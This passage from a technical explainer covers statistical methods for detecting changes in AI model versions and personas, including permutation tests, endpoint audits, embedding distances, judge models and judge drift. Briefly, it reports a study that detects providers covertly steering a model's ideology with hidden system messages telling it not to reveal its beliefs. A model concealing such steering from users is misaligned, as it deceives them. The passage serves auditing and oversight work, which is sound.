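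*Jensen–Shannon divergence* compares each distribution with the average of the two. If $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the versions' proportions in category $i$, and $m_i$ is the average of $p_i$ and $q_i$, it is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i}$$

It ranges from 0 to 1, and for A and B it is about 0.011. Jensen–Shannon divergence is more sensitive than MMD to behaviour that used to be rare:

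| Change (invented) | Squared MMD | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement falls from 50% to 40% | 0.02 | 0.007 |
| Insults rise from 0% to 10% | 0.02 | 0.052 |

Comparing free-text answers directly doesn't work, because nearly every long answer is unique and even two runs of one version would have a divergence close to 1. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, instead calculate the similarity between every two answers in a baseline sample, then between each baseline answer and each answer in the second sample. They then take the divergence between these two sets of similarities.

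Their results show that a raw distance can mislead, because two nearly equal distances can differ in statistical significance. They put "Act as" and a role in front of a medical question and compared GPT-4's answers with those to the plain question. The role of a medical practitioner gave a divergence of 0.25 and the role of a child 0.27, and neither was statistically significant. The role of a conference reviewer gave 0.28, which was significant at the 1% level.

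This method can also miss a large change because it ignores how similar the new version's answers are to each other. Suppose A agrees half the time and disagrees half the time, while B always agrees. Two answers from A match half the time, and an answer from A matches one from B half the time, so the divergence is zero with A as the baseline. The squared MMD also includes the similarity among B's answers, and it equals $0.5 + 1 - 2 \times 0.5 = 0.5$. Making B the baseline would also reveal the difference.

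### The permutation test

A permutation test finds the noise floor from the answers the company already has. If A and B behave alike, the labels "A" and "B" are arbitrary, and swapping them between answers should make no difference. For one prompt with 50 answers from each version, the company:

1. calculates the distance between A's answers and B's
2. puts all 100 answers in one pile
3. shuffles the pile and deals out 50 answers labelled A and 50 labelled B
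4. calculates the distance again
5. repeats the last two steps many times, for example 999
6. counts how many shuffled distances are at least as large as the real one

If the count is $c$ and the number of shuffles is $S$, the p-value is $(1 + c)/(1 + S)$. Adding 1 to both numbers counts the real arrangement along with the shuffles and prevents a p-value of exactly zero. When both versions have the same number of answers, the corrected and uncorrected distances give the same p-value.

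If the observed proportions match those in the example, roughly half of the shuffles will give a distance of at least 0.02, so the company will find no evidence of a change. This result is typical, because a test with 50 answers would detect the difference between A and B only about 18% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 310 answers from each version.

The shuffle is valid only if the answers would be interchangeable when the model's behaviour hasn't changed, which is another reason to interleave collection from the two versions. Rauba and colleagues warn against shuffling the similarities instead of the answers. The similarities aren't independent, because each answer contributes to many of them.

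When the set contains several prompts, the company shuffles labels within each prompt, so an answer about a wrong dose is never swapped with one about Sydney. It can then calculate a distance for each prompt and add them up, or average the answers over all prompts and calculate one distance. Adding up the distances reveals opposite changes on different prompts, which averaging first can hide.

Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, tested a way to detect providers that secretly steer a model's ideology. They asked several models general questions about religion or politics, with and without a biased system message, which sometimes told the model not to mention its beliefs. They then embedded the answers, averaged the embeddings for each condition and measured the similarity between the two averages. Over seven experiments, the test detected 444 of 454 biased messages (98%)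 and raised 5 false alarms in 196 unchanged pairs (3%).

However, the unchanged pairs used the same system message. Kröger and Barkett did not try a harmless edit, such as a request for shorter answers, which might also have triggered the test. Their results are good evidence that the test detects changes in system messages, but not that it can distinguish ideological changes from others.

### When the claim covers new prompts

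Shuffling within prompts tests for any difference on the prompts in the set. A company that wants to generalise to other prompts has to treat the prompt as the unit of analysis.

In *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, Helm and Priebe (2026) measured what happens when researchers use the wrong unit. An A/B test compares two alternatives, here two marketing messages. Language models played customers with different ages, jobs and incomes, and answered yes or no when asked whether a product interested them. Helm and Priebe took 50 ways of saying that someone wanted to buy sneakers and split them into two groups, so there was no real difference between the groups and any preference for one was a false alarm.

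They applied the ordinary *sign test*, which counts how many customers prefer the first group and compares the count with coin tosses. At the usual threshold, it should raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time. These are the actual rates for nine models, with five or ten wordings per group:

| Simulated customers | Sign test | Permutation test with the wording as the unit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% to 32% | 1% to 8% |
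| 50 | 31% to 72% | 2% to 8% |

A tenth model always answered yes, so neither test found a difference. The sign test fails because it treats the customers as independent, although they all respond to the same few wordings. If one group of wordings happens to be more appealing, most customers' answers shift in the same direction. Adding customers without adding wordings only makes the result look more certain.

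In the valid test, the researcher averages the difference over all customers for each wording, then randomly flips the signs of these averages many times and checks how often the overall average is as large as the real one. Adding wordings improved detection far more than repeating answers did. With 50 customers and Mistral's 14-billion-parameter model, the test had a 49% chance of detecting a difference between sneakers and boots with five wordings and 20 repetitions, and a 100% chance with 20 wordings and five repetitions.

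Helm and Priebe's results for five wordings are questionable. Five signs have only 32 possible combinations, and the two most extreme ones always count toward the p-value, so the smallest exact p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. The test as described should never give a p-value of 0.05 or less, yet they report many significant results. Either they sampled too few random flips or their program shuffled the data in another way. This doesn't affect the evidence against the sign test, but a company that uses sign flips needs at least six prompts and should have many more.

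Their formula also gives both messages the same wording effects, which would cancel when you subtract one message's result from the other's. The false alarms arose because the two groups contained different wordings. The company's versions answer the same prompts, so only the version-by-prompt interaction can mislead the company.

Take the earlier case of 40 prompts with 15 answers each, a version-by-prompt variance of 0.2 and a sampling variance of 1.5. Suppose A and B have the same average over all the prompts users might send. Shuffling answers within prompts would still give a significant difference between the averages for about a quarter of random sets of 40 prompts. The difference is real on those 40 prompts but would not carry over to new ones.

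To test a general claim, the company calculates the difference between B and A for each of the 40 prompts and flips the signs of those differences at random. For the three categories, it flips the signs of a prompt's three differences in proportion together, averages each category's differences over the prompts, and then squares the averages. If it squared first, the flips would have no effect, because a difference and its negative have the same square.

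### Auditing commercial endpoints

*Model Equality Testing*, the audit of Llama endpoints described earlier, first evaluated its MMD test in simulations. Models continued 25 short Wikipedia passages in five languages, with up to 50 tokens per answer at temperature 1. The test compared the original model's answers with those of altered copies. With the Hamming kernel and ten answers per passage, it had a median 77.4% chance of detecting an alteration.

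The chance varied widely between models and alterations. The last column gives the rate of false alarms when the copy was the original model:

| Model | Watermarked text | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights | No alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 100% | 93% | 79% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 62% | 100% | 8% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 54% | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 43% | 12% | 6% | 6% |

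For Gemma, the test flagged the version with 8-bit weights no more often than the unaltered model. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that two versions are the same, unless the tester knows how often the test detects real differences for that model. Zhang and colleagues likewise point out that passing the test doesn't certify that an unofficial reseller is honest.

Replacing a model with an unrelated one was much easier to detect. The test detected every such replacement, even when it compared characters instead of tokens, which makes detection harder. For pairs within the Llama family, the chance of detection fell to about 75%. Successive versions of a commercial assistant may be at least as similar as those pairs, so ten answers per prompt may not be enough for the company.

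For the commercial audit, the researchers collected answers from nine providers in the summer of 2024. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the full-precision weights and a common 16-bit form. This rule avoided flagging providers just for using the 16-bit form, but it also made other changes harder to detect. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, while those of Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed them all. Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together AI, a connection disclosed in the paper.

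The distances also showed how large the differences were. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the published weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Its answers were also less varied than the original's, possibly because it ran at a lower temperature than requested. Distance in characters is only a rough guide to quality, though. On a programming test, it accounted for about 39% of the variation in how much endpoints differed in accuracy.

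### Later tests

Newer methods reduce the number of answers an audit needs. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* takes one answer per prompt from the endpoint and many from a local copy of the model. It ranks the endpoint's answer among the local ones by a score based on their probabilities. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. *API-TAIL* doesn't need local answers. It estimates the temperature from the endpoint's answers, then checks how often their text is unusually improbable under the claimed model. Both methods require the model's weights or probabilities, so they are of little use to customers of a closed model.

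Two other methods suit frequent monitoring. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tracks the probabilities of a single output token after one short prompt, on services that reveal them. This can work because retraining or compressing a model usually affects all its weights, so even an unrelated prompt may reveal the change. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) also uses only the first token of each answer, and lists changes to the system message or the hardware among those it may detect. The company could use either method to decide when to run its full set of prompts, but neither measures how plainly the assistant corrects people.

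Text-based tests often flag a difference when the system message changes but the weights do not. *AgentProv* gave five small models three different system messages and compared their answers with those given without a system message. The MMD test from *Model Equality Testing* flagged 10 of the 15 comparisons (67%), and the rank-based test flagged 8 (53%). The MMD test flagged three of the five models even when the system message was a single space.

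*AgentProv* avoids most of these alarms by recording which tool a model chooses, for example one of several equivalent calendar programs, and ignoring the wording. It measures distance as in the worked example, by summing the squared differences in proportions. It flagged only 1 of the 15 comparisons (7%) but distinguished all 630 pairs of different models in the study, using 20 tasks with 50 answers each. It also distinguished all pairs among nine closed OpenAI models.

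The 67% is a false-alarm rate only if the test is meant to detect a change in the weights. The answers did differ, and a company that cares about what its users see would want to know that. But the company would learn little about warmth or bluntness from the choice of a calendar program.

In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) check individual tokens. The provider and the checker use the same random seed, so they should draw the same tokens except where small differences in arithmetic change the result. Over 98% of the tokens matched, and 300 tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights almost perfectly. This method is far more sensitive than comparing distributions, but the checker must be able to run the model. Two versions with different weights would fail the test immediately, even if they behaved similarly.

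### With enough answers, any two versions differ

As noted earlier, with a large enough sample, any of these tests will detect a difference between almost any two versions. Suppose B agreed 49% of the time instead of 50% and disagreed 21% of the time instead of 20%. The company would have almost no chance of detecting the change with 50 answers from each version, but would detect it 80% of the time with about 30,000 from each.

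Real changes can be detectable long before that. In *Model Equality Testing*, extra training on code changed how Llama-3 8B continued Wikipedia passages, and the test detected this more than half the time after only 42 training steps. A p-value depends on both the size of a difference and the number of answers, so the company should also report the distance and its noise floor, and decide separately whether the difference matters.

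Karvonen and colleagues partly address this by using several acceptable configurations, such as different types of processor, to set the alarm threshold, so differences within that range don't trigger it. This makes the test less sensitive. When they included two types of processor for one Qwen model, a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 became harder to detect. The company could use its baselines for version A to set a threshold in the same way.

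### Is B nearer to A than C is?

Another option is to compare two distances. Bounliphone, Belilovsky and colleagues (2015), in *A Test of Relative Similarity for Model Selection in Generative Models*, developed a test of which of two candidates lies closer to a reference. The company could use it to choose between B and another possible replacement, C, if it wants to preserve A's manner. Let $D_{AB}$ and $D_{AC}$ be the corrected squared distances. With $n$ answers from each version, the test uses

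$$z = \frac{D_{AC} - D_{AB}}{\sqrt{(\sigma^2_{AB} + \sigma^2_{AC} - 2\sigma_{AB,AC})/n}}$$

where the $\sigma$ terms describe how much the two distances vary and how much they vary together. They vary together because both use the same answers from A. Splitting those answers into two halves would remove the connection but make the test less powerful. A large positive $z$ supports the claim that B is nearer.

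Suppose C agrees, hedges and disagrees in proportions 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Its squared distance from A is 0.08, and B's is 0.02. If the estimates equal these true distances, 50 answers from each version give a p-value of about 0.15, and 200 give about 0.02.

The formula is valid only if both candidates differ from the reference. If C were a rerun of A, $D_{AC}$ would not vary as the formula assumes. The company therefore can't use this test to check whether B is further from A than a rerun of A is, and should use a permutation test instead.

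Bounliphone and colleagues tried their test on models that generate images of handwritten digits and faces, so their results provide no direct evidence about language models. The formula also assumes that answers are independent. To support a claim about new prompts, the company can calculate $D_{AC} - D_{AB}$ for each prompt and use the variation between prompts to measure uncertainty. It needs the corrected distances, because uncorrected ones would make the candidate with more varied answers look further from A than it is.

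## Measuring persona distance with embeddings and judge models

A test of distributions can show that versions A and B answer differently, but not whether the assistant has become colder or more evasive. *Persona distance* is a measure of how much two versions differ in character, computed from their responses. The company can base it on embeddings or on the verdicts of a judge model. Embeddings take little compute, but they respond to almost any change, so a change in layout can be mistaken for a change in character. A judge model can name the trait that changed, but only if a person or another model has proposed that trait.

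### From answers to a distance

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a text, arranged so that similar texts lie close together. A separate model produces it. The company also needs a *reference persona*, which is version A with a system message that deliberately changes its character, for example by making it reluctant to correct people. It then takes these steps:

1. Embed every answer from A, a rerun of A, B and the reference persona.
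2. For each prompt, average the embeddings from each source.
3. For each prompt, calculate the squared distance from A's average to each of the other three averages, then average these squared distances over all prompts.
4. Subtract the rerun's squared distance from the other two.
5. Divide B's result by the reference persona's, and take the square root.

With $D^2$ for a squared distance, $A'$ for the rerun and $R$ for the reference persona, the result is

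$$\text{persona distance} = \sqrt{\frac{D^2_{AB} - D^2_{AA'}}{D^2_{AR} - D^2_{AA'}}}$$

Suppose the squared distances from A are 0.05 for the rerun, 0.15 for B and 0.21 for the reference persona (invented numbers). Subtracting the rerun's 0.05 from the other two gives a persona distance of $\sqrt{0.10/0.16} \approx 0.79$, so B is about 79% as far from A as the reference persona is. Without the subtraction, even the rerun would seem to be about half as far from A as the reference persona.

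The subtraction comes before the square root because sampling noise inflates the squared distance. If A's and B's answers to a prompt have variances $v_A$ and $v_B$, summed over all the numbers in the embedding, then sampling $n$ answers from each version adds $v_A/n + v_B/n$ to the squared distance. Comparing A with its own rerun gives $2v_A/n$. If B's answers vary more than A's, subtracting that amount leaves some noise, so the company should rerun B too and subtract the average of the two reruns' squared distances. The same applies to the reference persona.

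Comparing answers within each prompt keeps the topic from dominating the measured distance. Li, Kreuzwieser and Peters (2025), in *When Meaning Stays the Same, but Models Drift*, embedded models' answers to ten tasks and found that the answers clustered by task. The test that Kröger and Barkett used averages over all prompts first, so opposite changes on different prompts can cancel out.

Embeddings of a model's answers can differ a lot even when the version stays the same. Li and colleagues measured cosine distance, which is 0 for embeddings that point the same way and 1 for embeddings at right angles. When they reworded a prompt without changing its meaning, the average distance between answers was 0.42 for GPT-3.5 and 0.64 for the much older GPT-2 Large. These distances reflect both sampling noise and the change in wording.

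### Which way the version moved

Two versions can be far apart without differing in the trait the company cares about. Suppose only two numbers in the embedding change, each by the same amount on every prompt. The reference persona shifts A's answers by (0.4, 0), and B shifts them by (0.1, 0.3). The squared lengths of these shifts are 0.16 and 0.10, as in the example above. But in the direction of the reference persona, B moves only $0.1/0.4 = 25\%$ as far. Most of its movement is unrelated to reluctance to correct people.

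With real embeddings, the company multiplies the two shifts number by number, adds up the products and divides by the reference persona's corrected squared distance:

$$\frac{(\bar b - \bar a)\cdot(\bar r - \bar a')}{D^2_{AR} - D^2_{AA'}}$$

The bars mark averages, and $\bar a'$ comes from the rerun. If both shifts started from the same average for A, any error in that average would push them in the same direction and make B look more like the reference persona than it is.

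### When a change of layout looks like a change of character

The rest of B's movement could come from something as trivial as bullet points. Length and topic can also have a large effect on an embedding.

Embedding distances can easily mix up topic and character. In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) had models play 500 personas in conversation with another model, and embedded everything each persona wrote. With GPT-4o-mini in both roles, conversations by the same persona were 0.09 apart on average, and those by different personas about 0.5. Much of this separation may come from what the personas talked about rather than from their character, because each persona also had an occupation, a city and one of 44 subjects to discuss, such as a legal or financial problem.

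The conversation partner mattered too. When DeepSeek-V3.2 replaced GPT-4o-mini as the partner, the distance within a persona rose to 0.34, even though GPT-4o-mini still played the personas. A company that tests its assistant with simulated users should use the same simulated user for both versions.

One way to control for length is to pair each answer from A with an answer from B that responds to the same prompt and has a similar word count, say within 10%. This matching can remove part of the real change, because a version that explains mistakes will write more than one that ignores them. The company should report the distance with and without matching.

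For layout, another model can rewrite every answer as plain paragraphs, keeping the content and tone, without knowing which version wrote it. The danger is that the rewriting also removes warmth or bluntness. The company can check this with two changes whose nature it knows. The reference persona is a positive control, which should remain distinct after rewriting. A with an instruction to use bullet points is a negative control, which should become almost indistinguishable from A. These are invented persona distances:

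| Source | Original answers | Rewritten answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun of A | 0 | 0 |
| A with bullet points | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Reference persona | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.79 | 0.25 |

Most of B's apparent change here was in layout. The reference persona scores 1 in both columns by definition, so the company also has to check its unscaled distance. If the rewriting had shrunk that distance to almost nothing, it would have removed character along with layout, and the second column would be useless.

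### Averages and whole clouds

A distance between averages misses changes in spread. Suppose all of A's answers to a prompt lie at 0 on some scale, while half of B's lie at −1 and half at 1. The averages are identical, but the energy distance between the two sets of answers is $2 \times 1 - 0 - 1 = 1$.

Whole-cloud distances require several answers to each prompt and have no direction, so they can't show whether B moved towards the reference persona. It makes sense to calculate both the whole-cloud distance and the distance between averages. If the clouds are far apart but the averages are close, B's answers have probably become more or less variable, and someone should read the most unusual ones.

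### Placing many models on one map

Hayden Helm, Carey Priebe and their colleagues have developed a way to compare many models at once. *Statistical inference on black-box generative models in the data kernel perspective space* (Helm, Acharyya and colleagues, 2024) represents each model by the average embedding of its answers to each query in a fixed set. The distance between every two models is calculated, and *multidimensional scaling* then places the models as points on a map so that the distances between points match the calculated ones. Models that answer alike end up close together. Two versions would give only two points, so the company would need to add reruns, older versions and altered personas to the map.

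In one experiment, the "models" were 550 copies of one small Llama model, each with a different sentence placed before every question. Half the sentences described the statistician R. A. Fisher's scientific work, and half described his support for eugenics. The map, built from answers to 100 questions about Fisher, clearly separated the two groups. A model's nearest neighbour on the map also helped predict how often the model would say yes to "Was RA Fisher great?", which was not one of the 100 questions. All the copies had the same weights, so a separation on such a map does not show that the weights differ.

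Another experiment used 58 models, many of them modified or merged copies of others. With enough queries, a model's nearest neighbour on the map was a better predictor of how toxic its answers were than its relatives in the family tree. This is encouraging for studying character, since toxicity is closer to character than accuracy is.

The map depends on the queries. When Helm and colleagues tried to tell which of 50 models had extra training on political questions, ten political queries worked about as well as fifty queries on unrelated topics. *Consistent estimation of generative model representations in the data kernel perspective space* (2024), which supplies much of the theory, likewise presents its results as specific to a given set of queries.

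The measured distance can also depend on the number of queries. The 2024 inference study divides the combined difference over $m$ queries by $m$, while *Concentration bounds on response-based vector embeddings of black-box generative models* (2025) divides it by $\sqrt{m}$. If two versions differ by 0.4 on every query, the first formula gives 0.063 with 40 queries and 0.020 with 400, while the second gives 0.4 both times. Either formula works within one map, but only the second lets the company compare distances from prompt sets of different sizes.

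The 2024 method compares only averages, which the paper describes as a limitation. In *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*, Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026) replaced the distance between averages with energy distance. But they ran their experiments at temperature zero with one answer per query, so the answers to each query had no spread, and the results don't show whether energy distance detects changes in it.

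Some prompts reveal a difference between models better than others. In one test, 100 configurations of a Mistral model each had a different system message, and half of the messages told the model to prefer natural, time-tested approaches. Requests for recommendations revealed which configurations had that instruction better than factual questions did, though both did better than chance. The researchers then used only the answers to estimate which queries were informative. Their sorting agreed only weakly with the designed one (0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but they still classified models better with the selected queries than with a random selection.

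The company could copy this approach by writing many system messages for A, half of them with an encouraging sentence, and finding the prompts where that sentence changes A's answers most. Selecting prompts this way would not exaggerate the difference between A and B, because B's answers play no part in the selection. *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses* (2026) uses the same kind of map to predict a new model's benchmark score from the stored answers and scores of earlier models.

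### Trait ratings and paired choices

Asking a judge model about one trait is the most direct way to describe a difference in terms of character. In a *trait rating*, the judge reads one answer and gives it a number, such as the correction score. In a *paired choice*, it reads A's and B's answers to the same prompt and decides which corrects the user more plainly.

Paired choices can reveal small differences that a rating rounds away, but they show how often the versions differ rather than by how much. If B scores 0.4 points lower than A for plainness on every prompt, a sensitive judge would pick A as plainer every time. If B scores 4 points lower on one prompt in ten and the same on the rest, the judge would pick A 10% of the time and call the others ties. The average drop is 0.4 points in both scenarios, but the second may be more dangerous.

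Both methods measure only the traits on the company's list. If B had also begun to flatter users, a plainness score might not show it.

### VibeCheck

In *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o read small batches of prompts with two models' answers and proposed axes on which the answers differed, such as formal to friendly. Two other models then judged which answer was higher on each axis. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie. The system dropped axes on which the judges agreed too little or the models differed too little. It then looked for new axes in the pairs of answers it still could not tell apart.

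In real user conversations, the resulting traits distinguished Llama-3-70B's answers from GPT-4's with 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. They predicted which answer users preferred only 61% of the time. Llama was friendlier and funnier, and used more typographic emphasis.

Dunlap and colleagues also compared their system's findings with those of 200 people who had read answers by humans and by ChatGPT. The system matched eight of the people's ten observations, though some matches are loose. For example, the researchers counted caution about giving advice as a match for showing less bias and harmful content. The two observations it missed were that ChatGPT may invent facts and that it sticks strictly to the question. Three of the system's top ten traits amounted to ChatGPT giving longer or more detailed answers, so here too differences in length can displace differences in character.

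The filter for differences was weak by later standards. An axis passed if one model led by at least 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. With 100 pairs and no ties, an axis with no real difference would often pass, because the score's standard error would be 0.10. The 80% accuracy came from separate data, so it is good evidence that the traits together distinguish the models, but not that each trait reflects a real difference.

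### Proposing differences and testing them blind

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, added a stricter test. Their method compares a model with a modified copy:

1. It groups prompts by subject and collects answers from both models.
2. Within each group, it divides the prompts into two separate sets.
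3. A strong model (GPT-5) reads about 20 answers from each model in the first set and describes how they differ.
4. A cheaper model reads this description and one answer from the second set, without knowing its source. It then rates from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits one model rather than the other.
5. A statistical test checks whether the ratings separate the two models, with a Benjamini–Hochberg correction for the number of descriptions.

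They report the separation as an *AUC*, the probability that a random answer from one model gets a higher rating than a random answer from the other. An AUC of 0.5 means the ratings separate the models no better than chance.

As a positive control, they told Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to answer as one of 36 kinds of person, such as a Buddhist or someone who wants power, and looked for the change using prompts on 35 other themes. On average, 34.6 of the 35 descriptions passed the test, with a mean AUC of 0.94. At least one description matched the assigned persona in every run, but this is easy to achieve by chance. If the judge model wrongly matched only 5% of unrelated descriptions, a set of 35 would still produce at least one match in 83% of runs. A more useful measure is the share of themes that revealed the persona, which averaged 65% and ranged from 10% for opposition to LGBTQ rights, which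 the model seldom expressed, to 88% for a desire to influence the world.

They then examined three real modifications. These are the average numbers of descriptions that passed, over three runs:

| Modification | Statements to agree or disagree with (135 tested) | Sentences to finish (50) | Questions about misconceptions (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25 | 13 |
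| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37 | 13 |
| Removing knowledge of Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The edited model is the best example of why open-ended discovery is needed. It agreed with statements about personality and values at nearly the same rates as before the edits, so a fixed questionnaire would have missed the damage. But it often went off topic to mention Belarus, Albania or the Soviet Union, and one of the ten edits had made Tirana, Albania's capital, the answer to a question.

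The zero for Harry Potter is reassuring about false positives, but the procedure could also have missed a small change. With 400 ratings per description, the first description to pass would need an AUC of roughly 0.6. The company should also run the whole procedure on A and its rerun to check for false alarms caused by a change in the service.

A description can pass even if only part of it is true. "B is gentler and uses more bullet points" could pass because of the bullet points alone. Pope and colleagues acknowledge that their descriptions often bundle several differences. For the model trained on reasoning, the ratings separated the two models' answers about narcissism with an AUC of 0.90, although agreement with narcissistic statements had barely changed. The new model analysed each statement step by step, which may reflect its format more than its character. The company should test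 each part of such a description separately.

The method is also less suited to small changes. If the blind ratings were as precise as the company's correction score, and all prompts were equally difficult, a fall of 0.4 with a sampling variance of 1.5 would give an AUC of about 0.59. By the paper's planning formula, detecting a difference that small with 80% probability among 135 descriptions could take about 700 ratings per description. The choice of rating model also matters more for subtle changes. For the edited facts, an average of 29 descriptions passed with one rating model and 14 with another, while for the reasoning model about 53 passed with either.

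### Directions inside the network

With open weights, the company can also examine *activations*, the numbers a network computes internally while it processes text. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) uses them to measure traits. The researchers told a model to show a trait, such as flattery, and then to avoid it. They subtracted the average activations in the second case from those in the first to get a direction. The further a new answer's activations lie along that direction, the more of the trait the answer should show. When the researchers trained two small open models further, shifts along such directions correlated strongly with changes in the traits. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applied the idea to whole characters and described a direction for how far a model has moved from its usual assistant persona.

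A direction found in A may not measure the same trait in B. Suppose a network has two internal numbers, the first for warmth and the second for length. If someone swaps them and adjusts all the weights to match, the network gives exactly the same answers, but the old direction for warmth now measures length. Nothing makes separately trained networks arrange their internal numbers in the same way, and one network may have more of them than another. Versions that share their first stage of training are probably more similar, but the company should test this by telling B to be reluctant to correct people and checking whether its activations move along A's direction for that trait.

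Evaluators could instead find a new direction in each version and scale it by that version's own response to the instruction. But if B follows instructions more closely than A, B's unit will be larger, so the same amount of a trait will look smaller. A third option is to pass both versions' written answers through A's network and measure them along A's direction. This gives both the same scale but, like an embedding, measures only what B writes, not how B works internally.

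### Choosing a method

| Method | Main threat to validity | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding distance | Layout, length and topic | One embedding per answer | Which trait changed |
| Trait rating | The judge's idea of the trait may differ from a user's | One judge call per answer | Traits nobody listed |
| Paired choice | The order of the answers | Two judge calls per pair | The size of the difference |
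| Open-ended discovery | Descriptions that bundle several differences | Hundreds of judge calls per description | Rare behaviour and small changes |
| Directions inside the network | A direction can change meaning between versions | Open weights and the hardware to run them | Everything about closed models |

Discovery costs less than the number of calls suggests. Pope and colleagues paid about $0.09 to test each description, or around $18 for 200. This excludes the cost of generating the 16,000 to 82,000 answers they used for each combination of modification and prompt collection.

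The company could use embeddings on every release because they take little compute, and run open-ended discovery when the distance is clearly above the noise floor. It can then turn each surviving description into a trait rating and apply it to prompts not used in the discovery. It should rate plainness on every release anyway, because a fall of 0.4 might be too small for the other methods to detect.

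### Checking the result against human readers

A distance or rating measures character only if people notice the same thing. To check a rating or a paired choice, the company can draw a random sample of answer pairs, hide which version wrote each answer, shuffle the order and ask at least two people which answer shows more of the trait. The sample should include pairs that match A with its rerun and A with the reference persona. The readers' agreement with each other is the standard for the judge model, because it can't be expected to agree with people more than they agree among themselves.

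In a small check of this kind, Pope and colleagues had two people and the judge model decide whether each of 60 descriptions matched its assigned persona. The two people agreed with each other on 77% of the descriptions. One agreed with the judge on 83%, and the other on 77%. With only 60 descriptions, the 95% interval around 77% runs from about 65% to 86%, so the study can't show whether the judge was better or worse than a person. Both people were co-authors, so the company should use readers with no stake in the result.

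An embedding distance doesn't identify a trait that readers could be asked about, so it needs a different check. The company can show readers three answers to the same prompt, two from one version and one from the other, and ask them to pick the odd one out. Guessing succeeds a third of the time on average, so over 300 trials spread across many prompts it would usually give a success rate between 28% and 39%. If readers do no better than that with A and B but easily pick out the reference persona, the embedding distance between A and B reflects something that people don't notice. If they succeed with the original answers but not with the rewritten ones, they were probably noticing the layout.

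## Checking that the judge itself has not changed

A judge model assigns the correction score, so if the provider updates the judge between two measurements, an assistant that hasn't changed can get a different score.

Suppose the company scored A's answers in March and B's in September, and the judge changed in between. These invented averages show how the new judge could account for the whole fall from 6.2 to 5.8:

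| Who scored the answers | A | B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| March judge for A, September judge for B | 6.2 | 5.8 | −0.4 |
| March judge for both | 6.2 | 6.3 | +0.1 |
| September judge for both | 5.7 | 5.8 | +0.1 |

Real judges can shift by this much. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) had two Gemini models score about 1,500 assistant answers on five scales and 1,500 summaries on four, with every scale running from 0 to 1. Replacing gemini-3.1-pro with gemini-3.5-flash raised the average on eight of the nine scales by 0.02 to 0.07, which would be 0.2 to 0.7 points on the correction score. Moving from Pro to Flash is a bigger step than most updates, though Li calls it a silent version bump. Telling the same judge to be stricter lowered one average by 0.23.

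### Rescoring old and new answers together

The company already saves every raw answer, so the remedy is to have one judge score both versions' answers in the same session:

1. Remove version names and dates, put all the answers in one pile and shuffle it.
2. Have one judge, with fixed instructions and settings, score each answer in a separate call.
3. Save the judge's full reply as well as the number.
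4. Match the scores to the versions only after the scoring is complete.

An open-weight judge is the easiest to keep unchanged. A dated snapshot of a closed judge is less certain to stay the same, but shuffling the answers before judging limits the effect of a change partway through, just as interleaving does when the company collects answers.

Rescoring 600 answers from each version would cost only about $2 in total, at the price Li paid for the stronger judge (about $0.0016 per call).

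Saving the judge's replies helps to explain odd results. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had pairs of judges debate which of two answers was better. Some debates seemed to raise accuracy by about 30 percentage points. But the program recorded a vote for answer A when it couldn't read a judge's first verdict, and the researchers hadn't saved the replies, so they can't tell how much of the gain came from the debate.

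### Anchors for a live service

A company that scores its assistant continuously can't rescore everything each day. Li's solution is an *anchor set*, a fixed collection of answers that people have already scored. The current judge rescores one of these answers at regular intervals. A change in the product can't affect these old answers, so if the judge's scores move away from the human scores, the judge must have changed.

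Testing the anchors repeatedly makes false alarms more likely. When Li applied a conventional 5% test after every new anchor score, the test raised a false alarm in 75% of streams in which nothing had changed. Li's own method works like a series of bets. Each series starts with a stake of 1 and bets on each anchor that the judge has changed in one direction, either stricter or more lenient. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets make no profit on average, so the stake has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, the level that triggers an alarm. Running ten such series, one for each direction on each of five scales, keeps the total risk of a false alarm at or below 10%, however often someone checks.

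With 200 anchors, one at every fifth item, this method detected the switch from Pro to Flash in 60 of 60 runs on assistant answers and 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 anchors, one at every twentieth item, it detected the switch in only 4 of 60 runs on assistant answers and 4 of 60 on summaries. All these runs replay the same switch, so they are weak evidence of how well the method detects other changes of judge.

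If the company has lost A's raw answers, it can also use the anchors to adjust A's old average, but this works only if changing the judge shifts A's scores by as much as it shifts the anchors' scores. For example, if the new judge scores the anchors 0.5 points lower than the old one did, the company would subtract 0.5 from A's old average.

### Three judge updates on the same proposals

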